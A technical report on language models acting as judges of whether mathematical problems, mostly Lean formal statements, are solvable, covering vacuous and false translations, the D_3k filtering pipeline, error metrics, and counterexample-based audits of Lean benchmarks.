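# Language models as judges of whether a mathematical problem is solvable

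## What it means for a mathematical problem to be solvable

A solvability label is a judgment about whether a mathematical problem has a solution. Dataset builders label each problem before using it to train or test a language model, called the solver. They usually get the labels from another language model, called the judge, and discard the problems it labels unsolvable.

People who build large training sets need to label problems as solvable or unsolvable because models now write or translate many of the problems, and some of the results have no solution. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, drew 5,000 machine-translated theorems from an existing collection and dropped every one that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove because of a translation error. This left 3,323 theorems, so one model's judgment removed about a third of the sample. The solver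 made eight attempts at every problem on each pass, and training passed over the data more than 230 times, so it would have made over 1,800 attempts at each unprovable theorem without earning a reward. Whether it was right to remove that third depends first on what "impossible" means, and then on how well the model judges it.

### Formal statements

The theorems in that sample were formal statements in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. A formal statement is a theorem written precisely enough for a program to check any proposed proof of it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Lean turns each proof into an explicit term in its underlying logic, which a small trusted program called the kernel then checks. In autoformalization, a model translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal statement. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal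 statement, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses, but it does not guarantee that the statement matches the problem someone had in mind.

Three small theorems about a natural number n, with their proofs left out, illustrate what can happen:

```
theorem no_premise       (n : ℕ)             : n - 1 + 1 = n
theorem positive_premise (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : n - 1 + 1 = n
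theorem empty_premise    (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

The equation in `no_premise` fails at n = 0, though it looks obviously true. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction returns 0 when the result would otherwise be negative. The Lean reference manual lists 8 − 20 = 0 among its examples. At n = 0 the left side is therefore 0 + 1 = 1, while the right side is 0. So `no_premise` is false, and it is refutable because its negation can be proved. The negation is only that the equation does not hold for every n, so one counterexample is enough to prove it.

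With the added premise 0 < n, `positive_premise` is provable. `empty_premise` instead assumes n < 0, and since no natural number is below zero, it holds for every n that meets its premise. Lean accepts a one-line proof of it, and would also accept a proof of n = n + 5 under the same premise. A statement like this is vacuous, meaning that its premises contradict each other (here, n is a natural number and n is negative), so it can be proved whatever its conclusion is.

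Lean deliberately defines subtraction this way so that every operation returns a value and users need not prove that each subtraction or division is legitimate. It sets 1/0 = 0 for the same reason. But the convention can mislead translators. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. This is true, since b = a + 2 always works. In Lean's natural numbers, however, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so b² − 4b + 5 is never less than 5. It therefore cannot equal 2, which is 1² + 1, and the translated theorem can be disproved.

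Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list another FormalMath problem, about a sequence whose terms a_d, summed over the divisors d of n, give 2ⁿ for every positive n. The translation omits "positive". Lean's library assigns 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the premise becomes 0 = 1 and the statement is vacuous. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, had the same defect. It required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain infinite word. That excluded 0, even though shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged. The maintainers have since corrected the problem.

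*Lean-GAP* (2026) also applies "vacuous" to statements that are trivially true for other reasons, such as "there is an x such that True". Both kinds of vacuous statement are literally solvable, so a builder who wants to remove them has to check for them separately.

One way to sort statements is to try to prove both the statement and its negation. *FaithformBench* (2026) does this with the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, allowing two attempts, and records each statement as proved, refuted or inconclusive. A proof or disproof is a certificate that settles the label regardless of the judge's opinion, though vacuous statements can also be recorded as proved. "Inconclusive" means only that this prover found neither a proof nor a disproof in the attempts allowed.

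A statement may also be independent of the axioms in use, meaning that they neither prove nor disprove it. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's 1878 conjecture that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it (both results assume that the axioms are consistent). Han and van Doorn (2020), in *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, checked the whole argument in Lean. They constructed two models (structures in which all the axioms hold), one where the hypothesis is true and one where it is false. Anything the axioms prove must hold in every model, so they prove neither the hypothesis nor its negation. Independence is always relative to a set of axioms,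 and if the continuum hypothesis is itself added as an axiom, it has a one-line proof.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide provability for every statement. For any computer program P, there is a formal statement that P eventually stops. In a sound system, that statement is provable exactly when P does stop, because a record of the run amounts to a proof. A procedure that decided provability could therefore predict whether any program stops. One could then write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, looping forever if the procedure predicts that it stops and stopping if the procedure predicts that it loops. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist.

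A program can still search for an answer by listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one. If the statement is provable or refutable, the program will eventually find a proof or disproof. If the statement is independent, the search runs forever, and no general method can determine when to stop. So a long search that finds no proof does not establish that none exists. Independent statements are probably very rare in textbook and competition material, the source of most of these datasets.

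Provability is also separate from faithfulness. A faithful formalization has the same meaning as the original problem, so if the original is false, the formalization is too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) lists several false originals, including a claim about "any proper normal subgroup" of a group. The claim fails for the trivial subgroup, so an exact translation of it can be refuted.

Translation errors often leave a statement provable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses 367 statements from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook problems, and 204 of them are labeled incorrect. Of these, 75 are stronger than the original, 55 are weaker, and 64 are incomparable with it. The other 10 come from originals that were ambiguous or wrong. A stronger statement may be false, but a weaker one follows from the original and is therefore provable whenever the original is true, so a filter for solvability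 should not remove it.

### Problems in ordinary language

Outside Lean, people use "unsolvable" for at least four situations, and each calls for a different response from the builder.

An ill-posed problem has missing, ambiguous or contradictory conditions, so it has no single determined answer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWEDIT*, give the example of a warehouse foundation 20 metres long and 0.6 metres deep, with concrete at $300 per cubic metre. The architect's plans set the width at 60% of the length, which is 12 metres, but the building code requires at least 15 metres. The concrete costs $43,200 by the plans and $54,000 at the code's minimum, so the problem has to be repaired or dropped.

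A sound problem may come with a wrong answer key. An item in ProverBench, another Lean benchmark, gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that x and u are swapped. For n = 1, the printed formula gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, and the two sides of the equation equal 28 and 40. Swapping the letters back gives x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16. If the item asks which integers satisfy the equation, the problem is sound and only the key needs correcting. With the wrong key, every correct answer would be marked wrong, and the problem might start to look impossible. If the item is instead a theorem to prove, it is false, because the wrong formula is part of the claim.

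An open problem is a well-posed problem whose answer nobody yet knows. Whether ZFC settles the continuum hypothesis was open until 1963. A label of "open" needs a date because it depends on what is known at the time, and can become outdated even though the question stays the same.

Finally, a problem may be too hard for a particular model. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into 24. The study used exhaustive search to establish which instances have a solution. On the same solvable instances, DeepSeek-V3.2-R scored 98% and GPT-5.1-Low scored 14%.

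Only an ill-posed problem is defective in itself. A judge that treats the other three the same way discards sound problems, including the hard ones that a builder may want most. Bailey and colleagues, for example, designed their whole training method around theorems the solver could not yet prove.

Tang and colleagues write that a problem with conflicting conditions is "typically not unsolvable but multiply solvable". Its conditions cannot all hold together, but smaller selections of them can. They define a reading as a consistent selection that gives a unique answer and would become inconsistent if any other condition were added. The full solution is the set of answers from all such readings. In one of their examples, a shopper is buying a backpack with two price tags, $40 and $50, and has heard of two discounts, 20% and 30%. The problem also includes a water bottle, sales tax and a store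 credit. Each pairing of a price with a discount gives a different reading, so there are four possible totals, $38.20, $42.52, $45.76 and $51.16. A well-posed problem is the special case with one reading.

This works well for the backpack but less well for some of the other examples. The warehouse code requires *at least* 15 metres, so setting aside the architect's figure allows any width from 15 metres upward, and $54,000 is only the lowest possible cost. Another example asks how much money a saver will have after two years, when she has mentioned three different sums she might invest. The problem doesn't say which sum she chooses, but nothing in it conflicts. It has three answers only because the text lists three options. If it listed none, no finite set of answers would be enough.

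How much the objection matters for labelling depends on what the builder stores with each problem. Tang and colleagues themselves observe that the main training methods assume a unique correct answer. If the builder can store only one answer, any answer key for the backpack problem is unfair to the solver, so "unsolvable" is the useful label. But a builder who wants a solver to notice conflicts and set out the alternatives would lose good training material by labelling such problems unsolvable. The choice also affects any test of the judge, because annotators who disagree about whether the backpack problem is solvable will score the same verdict differently. In the rest of this report, a problem counts as solvable only if it has a single determined answer, so conflicting conditions make a problem ill-posed.

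The conflicting width requirements leave the warehouse word problem without a determined answer, but they make a formal version in Lean provable. With both requirements as premises, the formal statement is vacuously true, so Lean would accept a proof that the concrete costs $43,200, $54,000, or nothing.

### Measuring a judge's errors

Take "unsolvable" as the class the judge is supposed to detect. Every problem then falls into one of four cells:

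| | Judge flags the problem | Judge lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | correctly removed (A) | wrongly kept (B) |
| Solvable | wrongly removed (C) | correctly kept (D) |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is A/(A + B), the share of unsolvable problems that the judge flags. Specificity is D/(C + D), the share of solvable problems that the judge does not flag. Precision is A/(A + C), the share of flagged problems that are unsolvable. It depends on the pool of problems as well as on the judge, because false alarms make up more of the flags when unsolvable problems are rare. If the judge may also answer "unknown", the builder needs a rule for which column to count that answer in.

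Researchers disagree on which class to treat as the one to detect, and the choice can make a weak filter look strong. In *FaithSieve* (2026), two experts reviewed 135 formal statements that an automatic gate had accepted or rejected. The gate tests faithfulness rather than solvability, but the same calculations apply to both. It accepted 105 of the 115 statements the experts judged faithful and rejected 7 of the 20 they judged unfaithful. The paper treats "faithful" as the class to detect, which gives 89% precision and 91% recall. Treating "unfaithful" as the class to detect gives 41% precision and 35% recall, with 91% specificity. Overall accuracy is not informative here, because the gate agreed with the experts on 83% of the statements, while accepting every statement would have scored 85%.

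Precision and recall can also differ widely. The mechanical checks in *ProofPatch* (2026) look for a counterexample or contradictory premises. They flagged 47 statements as unfaithful and were wrong about two, a precision of 0.96. Recall was only 5 to 8%, depending on whether a superfluous premise also counts as a flag, because most of the unfaithful statements were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. Removing only the flagged statements would discard almost no faithful ones, while leaving more than 90% of the unfaithful ones in place.

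## Asking a model to choose solvable, unknown or unsolvable

The 3,323 theorems that Bailey and colleagues kept form the dataset D_3k. Their April 2026 paper documents each filtering step and prints the prompt they gave GPT-5 mini, so readers can trace the labels from the raw collection to the finished dataset.

### Building D_3k

The theorems come from Goedel-Pset-v1, a collection of 1.64 million Lean statements that Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, produced mostly by machine translation. The main source was Numina, about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads, some of them synthetic. Two translation models each wrote eight Lean versions of every problem. The team discarded versions that did not compile, then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge four times whether each remaining version was faithful to the original problem. They kept versions judged faithful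 at least twice. A faithful translation of a false problem could therefore pass.

Bailey and colleagues then filtered the collection in four steps:

1. STP, a prover with 7 billion parameters, attempted each statement eight times. They dropped every statement it proved in more than half of its attempts.
2. Kimina-Prover-Preview, a somewhat stronger prover, made eight attempts at each statement and eight at its negation. They dropped a statement if Kimina proved the negation even once, because the statement is then false. They also dropped it if Kimina proved the statement itself more than twice.
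3. They drew 5,000 of the remaining statements at random.
4. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from August 2025, labeled each of the 5,000 "solvable", "unknown" or "unsolvable". They dropped the "unsolvable" ones, which left 3,323.

By the fourth step, the easy theorems and the false statements that Kimina could refute had been removed, so GPT-5 mini judged an unusually hard pool. Some statements in the pool already had proofs that Lean had accepted, because a statement stayed in if Kimina had proved it once or twice, or STP up to four times.

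### The prompt

The model receives a single Lean theorem and chooses one of three answers to whether it is solvable. "Yes" means that some proof exists. The prompt includes a note that a theorem with two contradictory premises counts as solvable because it is vacuously true. "Unknown" means that the model is not sure. "No" means that the conclusion cannot be proved from the premises. The model must reason first and then output exactly one of three machine-readable tags.

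In the main text, Bailey and colleagues describe the removed theorems as impossible to prove "due to a formalization error". GPT-5 mini wasn't asked whether there was such an error, and it could not have known, since it never saw the original problem. Its label concerns only whether the formal statement can be proved, regardless of how well it translates the original.

Asking for the reasoning before the verdict makes sense because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. If the verdict comes first, the reasoning after it can only justify it. A judge that answers at once could easily miss the counterexample to `no_premise`, n = 0. The instruction probably matters less for GPT-5 mini, which reasons before answering anyway, than for older models. In the same project, Bailey and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano sort the theorems by topic and difficulty,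 and told it to answer in two words without reasoning. Mistakes in those labels do little harm because the labels only describe the dataset.

The note on contradictory premises makes the label match the solver's reward, which depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof. Without the note, a judge could reasonably treat a contradiction as a defect and answer "unsolvable". The wording is slightly too narrow because it mentions only two premises that contradict each other. In `empty_premise`, a single premise, n < 0, is impossible, and three premises can conflict even when every pair is consistent. A capable model would probably generalize from the note, but a more careful version would cover any premises that cannot all hold.

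"Unknown" means that the judge is unsure whether the theorem can be proved. An independent statement has no proof, so under this prompt it belongs with "unsolvable". The paper does not explain why "unknown" theorems stay in the dataset, but the choice suits its purpose. Bailey and colleagues wanted theorems that their solver could not yet prove, and a judge is most likely to be unsure about those. In the error table of the previous section, "unknown" counts as letting the problem through, so it lowers the judge's sensitivity when the theorem is false and does not lower its specificity when the theorem is true.

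The prompt doesn't ask for a counterexample. For most false theorems in this material, "not provable" means that some values make the conclusion false. If GPT-5 mini had named those values, a program could have tested many of these counterexamples in Lean.

### How other rules would change the dataset

D_3k mixes "solvable" theorems with "unknown" ones, and Bailey and colleagues do not report how many of each it contains. If they had dropped the unknowns too, the dataset would have lost 50 theorems for every 1% of the sample labelled "unknown". Most of those theorems would probably have been hard, so removing them would have raised the solver's apparent ability. The best baseline, plain reinforcement learning on the 3,323 theorems, proved 1,977 of them at least once, or 59.5%. If 400 of the other 1,346 were "unknown", the same solver would have proved 67.6% of the dataset without them.

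Deleting "unknown" from the prompt would force GPT-5 mini to call each doubtful theorem either solvable or unsolvable. If its other verdicts stayed the same, the size of the dataset would fall between the present 3,323 and the smaller number left if every theorem judged unknown were removed, depending on how the model guessed.

Counting vacuous theorems as faults would also shrink D_3k, again by an unreported number. The negation filter cannot catch them, because a theorem whose premises never hold has no counterexample. A prover that finds the contradiction in the premises finishes quickly, so the filters for easy theorems would catch the obvious cases. Any that remain should have contradictions that are hard to find.

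Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran mechanical checkers over about 10,000 Lean problems from other benchmarks (13 variants, some of which overlap) and found a certified defect in 398, about 4%. At that rate, D_3k would contain about 130 defective problems. This comparison gives an order of magnitude at best, because the 398 include false theorems and unsound axioms as well as vacuous theorems, and the checkers miss contradictions that take real mathematics to find.

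### What the 1,677 removals could mean

GPT-5 mini removed 1,677 of the 5,000 theorems (33.5%) after Kimina had tried eight times to refute each one. Either Kimina failed to refute many false theorems, or GPT-5 mini removed many true ones, or both.

Kimina probably missed many false theorems. A false theorem that it can refute in one attempt out of twenty has about a two-in-three chance of surviving eight attempts. The earlier steps also raised the proportion of false theorems. If 10% of a collection's theorems are false, and the filters for easy theorems remove 60% of the collection, all of them true, then 25% of the remaining theorems are false. A high removal rate at the last step is therefore not absurd in itself.

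The case for the other explanation is that hard theorems often look false. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), a study of lemmas written by language models, experts tried to prove 94 statements that models had left unsolved and succeeded with 79. If the same share of the 5,000 theorems in the pool for D_3k had been provable, only about 800 would have lacked a proof, and more than half of GPT-5 mini's removals would have been mistakes. However, the pools differ, because the study used newly invented lemmas rather than translated competition problems, and no one had run a negation filter like Kimina's on the lemmas.

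The published counts fit both explanations. The two cases below use invented numbers that add up to the real totals:

| | Removals mostly right | Removals mostly wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unprovable theorems in the sample | 1,500 | 500 |
| Unprovable and removed | 1,400 | 400 |
| Unprovable and kept | 100 | 100 |
| Provable theorems in the sample | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| Provable and removed | 277 | 1,277 |
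| Provable and kept | 3,223 | 3,223 |

The share of removals that are mistakes is 17% in the left column and 76% in the right. In both columns the remaining dataset has 3,223 provable theorems and 100 unprovable ones, so nobody could work out which column is closer to the truth by studying the theorems that remain.

That limits what later training can contribute. The baseline's 1,977 proofs confirm that GPT-5 mini was right not to flag those theorems. *CompassPlay* (2026), a later self-play study, used the same 3,323 theorems as its targets, and its best run proved 2,031. Both results concern theorems that passed the filter. A later section calculates how many errors the remaining theorems contain.

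Bailey and colleagues report no check of the labels. They could have made a partial one with almost no extra work, because the provers had already proved some of the 5,000 theorems in the first two steps. Any "unsolvable" label on one of those theorems was certainly wrong, and counting such labels would have given a false-alarm rate for the easier part of the pool. For the rest, experts could examine a random sample of the removed theorems. A sample of fifty would be enough to tell the two columns apart, with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

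### Other ways to ask

The simplest format is a yes-or-no question. To select training problems, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, whether each problem had exactly one correct answer. This reduced 50,000 problems to about 36,000. To answer properly, the judge has to determine how many answers a problem has, which usually means solving it. "No" is the correct response to the backpack problem with two price tags, because its conditions conflict, but also to "Find a number whose square is 4", which is solvable but has two answers, 2 and −2. The rejection of about 14,000 problems therefore doesn't show that they are all unsolvable. The prompt also gave the judge no way to express doubt.

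Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EvolProver*, also used a two-way verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". They had a model write new Lean theorems by varying proven ones, each with a description in ordinary language. A judge then checked whether the two versions matched, whether the theorem was correct and whether its difficulty was appropriate. To be correct, a theorem had to be not only provable but also well formed and free of contradictions. Under this prompt `empty_premise` is "incorrect", whereas under the D_3k prompt it is "solvable". Each verdict is right for its own prompt, but pooling labels from the two prompts would mix two definitions. A bare "incorrect" would also not show whether the theorem was false or vacuous.

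An explicit option for doubt helps only if the judge uses it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues tested this on faithfulness. They had found 225 Lean translations in which two different answers both passed Lean, although the original problem had only one. In one, the problem was how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation left out the 4 and asked only for a divisor of 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6. (Both versions of the theorem are provable, so a perfect solvability judge would let them through.)

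Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged all 225 translations as "faithful", "unfaithful" or "uncertain". Of the 450 verdicts, 395 were "unfaithful", 54 were "faithful" and one was "uncertain". Lean had accepted two answers for each translation, which is strong evidence that a translation is bad, so the 54 "faithful" verdicts look like errors, and the judges gave them without expressing doubt. For 17 translations, both judges answered "faithful". When the researchers told them that Lean had accepted two values and asked why they had called the translations faithful, both judges reversed all 17 verdicts. The question was leading, so they may have changed their verdicts partly because of pressure and not only because of the new evidence.

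The prompt may partly explain this. It limited "uncertain" to cases where something was missing, such as a diagram or a definition, and required the verdict before the explanation. The D_3k prompt allows "unknown" for any lack of certainty. Still, if GPT-5 mini chose "unknown" as rarely as these newer models chose "uncertain", very few theorems in D_3k are labelled "unknown", and dropping them would have changed little.

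Repeated votes, like the four that Lin, Tang and colleagues collected for each statement, measure a model's doubt without relying on the model to report it. If each vote is right 80% of the time, a single vote rejects 20% of good statements and passes 20% of bad ones. Four votes, with a tie counting as a pass, would reject less than 3% of good statements and pass 18% of bad ones if their errors were independent. Four runs of one model on the same prompt tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

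Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each type of fault. The model answers yes or no and flags the case for human review when it is not confident. Each question requires less knowledge than the D_3k prompt does. For example, to check for a wrong domain, the model compares "positive integers" in the original with the type of n in Lean, and doesn't need to know whether the theorem is true. They ask the narrowest question only after a mechanical checker has found something suspicious, such as a subtraction of natural numbers. The model then looks for a condition elsewhere in the statement that makes the subtraction safe.

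Separate questions also show the builder what to repair, which a single "unsolvable" does not. But false alarms accumulate. If ten questions each wrongly flag 3% of sound statements, and their errors are independent, together they flag 26%. That is tolerable when a person reviews each flag, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues intend, but not when a program deletes every flagged statement. Some of the most important questions also require the original text. Of 31 statements that failed an expert audit in *MathlibLemma*, 25 lacked a necessary hypothesis or were underspecified. A judge given only the Lean theorem may detect that it is false, but the theorem doesn't show which condition the translator left out.

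A model can judge whether a Lean statement is faithful without solving the problem. The prompt in *Magenta* (2026) forbids the judge from solving it. The judge compares a Lean statement with a question and a proposed answer, and must approve the statement if it encodes the answer faithfully, even if the answer is wrong. This requires reading Lean well, but not finding a proof or a counterexample. The judge's approval therefore does not show whether the statement is provable, and a solvability filter should remove the faithful statements of wrong answers that this judge approves.

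*Fyan* (2026) replaces the one-shot comparison with a structured audit that grades how closely a Lean statement restates its source. On a test set of 300 statements, the audit rejected 39 that the original annotators had accepted. The researchers then relabeled all 300 by a stricter criterion, under which a statement must restate the source except for conversions that are obvious at a glance, and the false alarms fell to 10. Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. For example, the annotators had accepted a theorem that was false because the translation omitted the condition that a domain is connected. But the new criterion is also close to the audit's own, which favors the audit. A false alarm does less harm in *Fyan* than in D_3k, because the rejected statement goes back to the translator for another attempt instead of being lost.

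## Checking labels on formal statements against proofs and counterexamples

A judge's label on a formal statement is an opinion, but Lean can sometimes replace it with a proof. This can be a proof of the statement, a proof of its negation (usually by a counterexample), or a proof that its premises contradict each other. Contradictory premises make the statement vacuous, which counts as "solvable" under the D_3k prompt, though not every builder treats it that way.

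A label remains unverified when a search finds neither a proof nor a counterexample. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for n = 0 to 39 but not for n = 40, where it equals 1,681 = 41². The claim that it is prime for every natural number n is therefore false. But a program that tries values only up to 10 finds no counterexample, and a prover finds no proof because none exists, so neither search shows that the claim is false.

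A certificate's reliability also depends on the software that checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20 that let a search command, `apply?`, report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Another command, `native_decide`, accepts the result of compiled code, so its users have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of False. Anyone who uses proofs as labels should recheck them in a current version of Lean and list the axioms each one uses.

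### Searching for disproofs

Programs that look for counterexamples are older than language models. Nitpick, a 2010 tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, searches for a small finite structure in which a conjecture fails. Isabelle's Quickcheck tries random values, and the Lean package `plausible` also tests conjectures. These tools are most useful when a program can evaluate the claim, but much of mathematics is too abstract for that.

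Neural provers extended the search to any negation they could prove. DeepSeek-Prover (2024) searched for proofs of each machine-translated statement and its negation at the same time, and stopped when it found either. Several provers from 2024 and 2025 also try to disprove statements they fail to prove. By 2026, builders were using negation as a filter, for example with eight attempts per theorem for D_3k. By then, *FaithformBench* also recorded "inconclusive" as a separate outcome.

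These provers had learned mostly from true theorems, which gave them little practice at disproof. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, created practice material by removing a premise from theorems that already had proofs. If the theorem is that every x with properties H₁ and H₂ has property C, removing H₁ leaves the claim that H₂ alone guarantees C, and the task is to find an x that has H₂ but not C. For example, removing 0 < n from `positive_premise` gives `no_premise`, and the task is to find the counterexample n = 0.

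Some of these tasks have no solution, because a theorem may remain true without the premise. The researchers first discarded premises that the original proof did not use, but a different proof might not need a premise that the original proof used. They obtained 575,039 candidate tasks from 321,929 theorems.

The researchers trained two models together. One, based on Qwen3 8B, proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and the other, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, writes the Lean proof. Most attempts fail early in training, so the models have few successes to learn from. To help with this, the researchers added a smaller reward for proving that the proposed value violates the removed premise. Every counterexample must violate that premise, since otherwise the original theorem would guarantee the conclusion. With this reward, the models solved 49% of 3,000 held-out tasks in one attempt,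 compared with 43% without it.

Li and colleagues then compared the trained pair with nine other models, all from 2025, on three new test sets. With nine attempts per problem, the numbers of verified counterexamples were:

| Source of the statements | Statements | Best other model | Trained pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Textbooks of counterexamples | 1,058 | 224 | 302 |
| Steps in machine-written proofs | 3,000 | 234 | 295 |
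| Translations of FormalMath problems | 3,000 | 249 | 313 |

The last row most closely resembles dataset filtering. The researchers describe its 3,000 statements as unprovable, but the trained pair disproved only about 10% of them. The researchers acknowledge that the test sets contain errors, so some statements may be true. If most are false, nine attempts at a disproof miss about 90% of the false ones, and if most are true, most of the "unprovable" labels are wrong.

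The best of the other models in that row was a distilled version of Kimina-Prover, from the same family as the prover that filtered D_3k. This supports the suspicion that many false theorems survived the D_3k negation filter, though the pools and the exact models differ. Stronger provers would settle more of these statements. The small models here sometimes failed at simple arithmetic, or wrote proofs that did not use the counterexample they had been given.

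### Certified faults in published benchmarks

In June 2026 Ammanamanchi and colleagues published the audit cited in earlier sections. They ran automatic checkers over 13 variants of five Lean benchmarks. The checkers are static, meaning they examine the statement itself and do not need an attempted proof.

Three of the checkers look for outright failures. The first searches for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. The second tries to derive a contradiction from the premises, using simplification and linear arithmetic. The third looks for axioms, claims asserted in a file without proof.

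Most of the others look for hazards in Lean's conventions. For example, when a statement contains a − b for natural numbers, the checker tries to prove b ≤ a from the premises and issues a warning if it fails. This step recognizes only about 60% of the conditions that make an operation safe, so false alarms are common.

One problem in the audit gives P = t² − 12t + 180 for a day t from 1 to 6 and asks when P is 160, which happens on day 2. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction gives 0 when the result would be negative, so t² − 12t is 0 on all six days and P is always 180. The theorem "P = 160 exactly when t = 2" is then false at t = 2. A hazard checker would warn about the subtraction, and trying the six values would refute the theorem.

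The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a certificate:

| Benchmark | Variants | Problems, with repeats | Findings | Certified faults | Axioms | Counterexamples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 | 0 | 56 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 | 199 | 5 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 | 0 | 11 |
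| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 | 199 | 79 |

Half of the certified faults are axioms, all of them in ProverBench. The audit describes the 398 as certificates "of unprovability or vacuity", which does not fit an axiom. One of the axioms it prints states that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is true because −a/(1 + a) = −1 + 1/(1 + a). Making this an axiom lets a solver cite the claim instead of proving it, but the problem is still solvable.

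Excluding the axioms leaves 199 certified faults, or about 2% of the problems. That is half the 4% rate used earlier for a rough estimate of defects in D_3k. Only 79 of the faults are counterexamples. The published table does not break down the rest, which include vacuous theorems.

The totals also count many problems more than once. miniF2F appears in seven variants, two of which contain the same statements split differently into training and test sets, and the smaller FormalMath variant is a subset of the larger one. Figures for single releases are safer to use. The checkers refuted 55 of the 5,560 statements in the full FormalMath (1.0%), 5 of 325 in ProverBench (1.5%) and 5 of 371 in the original ProofNet (1.3%).

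These rates are minimums, because the search for counterexamples is shallow. An early CombiBench problem was to prove that pairs of 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 distinct midpoints. The formal translation did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false. A person sees this quickly, but a program that tries small numbers would miss it because it has no list of arrangements of 997 points to test.

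The checkers seem to find real faults. The corrected version of ProofNet has one counterexample, down from five, and one miniF2F port went from five in November 2023 to none in its current version. In a small experiment described in a later section, provers also failed on all 20 certified-faulty statements until the researchers corrected them.

### Models that screen the checkers' warnings

Since most findings are only warnings, Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether models could tell which warnings were real, using 55 from ProverBench that were classified by hand. In 42 cases the statement allowed the dangerous value, such as a zero divisor, and in the other 13 it ruled the value out but the checker failed to detect this. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.3% correctly, GPT-5.2 81.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 81.5% and DeepSeek-V3 68.5%.

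Calling every warning real would have scored 76%, and even the best model judged only three or four more warnings correctly than that. The published error counts are also inconsistent. They report that DeepSeek-V3 called 17 false alarms real, but the set contained only 13. The researchers may have scored some models against a different version of the labels, so the ranking is unreliable.

GPT-5.2 dismissed 7 of the 42 real warnings. In a larger run on ProverBench, it reduced 427 warnings to 277, and the audit reports that the remaining warnings covered all "known" real faults. But if GPT-5.2 made errors at the same rates there as in the test, the 150 discarded warnings would include about 50 real ones.

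A theorem can be provable even when a warning about it is correct. In Lean, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c is true for all real numbers, even without the premise that c is not zero, because Lean defines division by zero as 0 and both sides are then 0. A checker would still warn about the division, and a model would be right to confirm that nothing excludes c = 0. A builder who deleted every statement with a confirmed warning would lose provable theorems like this one.

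### Models that judge faithfulness

In the audit's second test, models compared Lean statements with the original problems. The test used 92 problems with known faults or corrections, taken from community reports and from differences between versions of a benchmark. For each problem, a model answered six separate questions, one for each type of fault, such as a missing premise or a wrong number system, for a total of 552 questions.

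GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a recall of 0.91, a precision of 0.24 and an accuracy of 54.6%. These rates imply roughly the following counts:

| | GPT-5.2 says yes | GPT-5.2 says no |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fault of this type present | 77 | 8 |
| No fault of this type | 243 | 224 |

Recall depends only on the top row, where GPT-5.2 found 77 of 85 faults. Precision depends on the left column, where 243 of its 320 flags were wrong. GPT-5.2 answered yes to about half of the questions where the right answer was no, and those questions outnumbered the faults by more than five to one. If half of the questions had involved a fault and its error rates had stayed the same, about 64% of its flags would have been right. On the actual questions, always answering no would have been 85% accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did best of the models, with an accuracy of 68.1% and a precision of 0.30.

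The scoring probably makes the judges look worse than they are, because a model can find a fault but assign it to the wrong type. One example in the prompts asks for the smallest integer n such that 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. The Lean version uses whole-number division, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the smallest n becomes 9. The prompts list this as a wrong definition, but their description of a wrong number system also mentions truncating division. A model that answers yes to both questions has found the fault, but one of its answers still counts as a false alarm. The audit does not report how often the models flagged a problem that had no fault at all, which would matter more to a builder.

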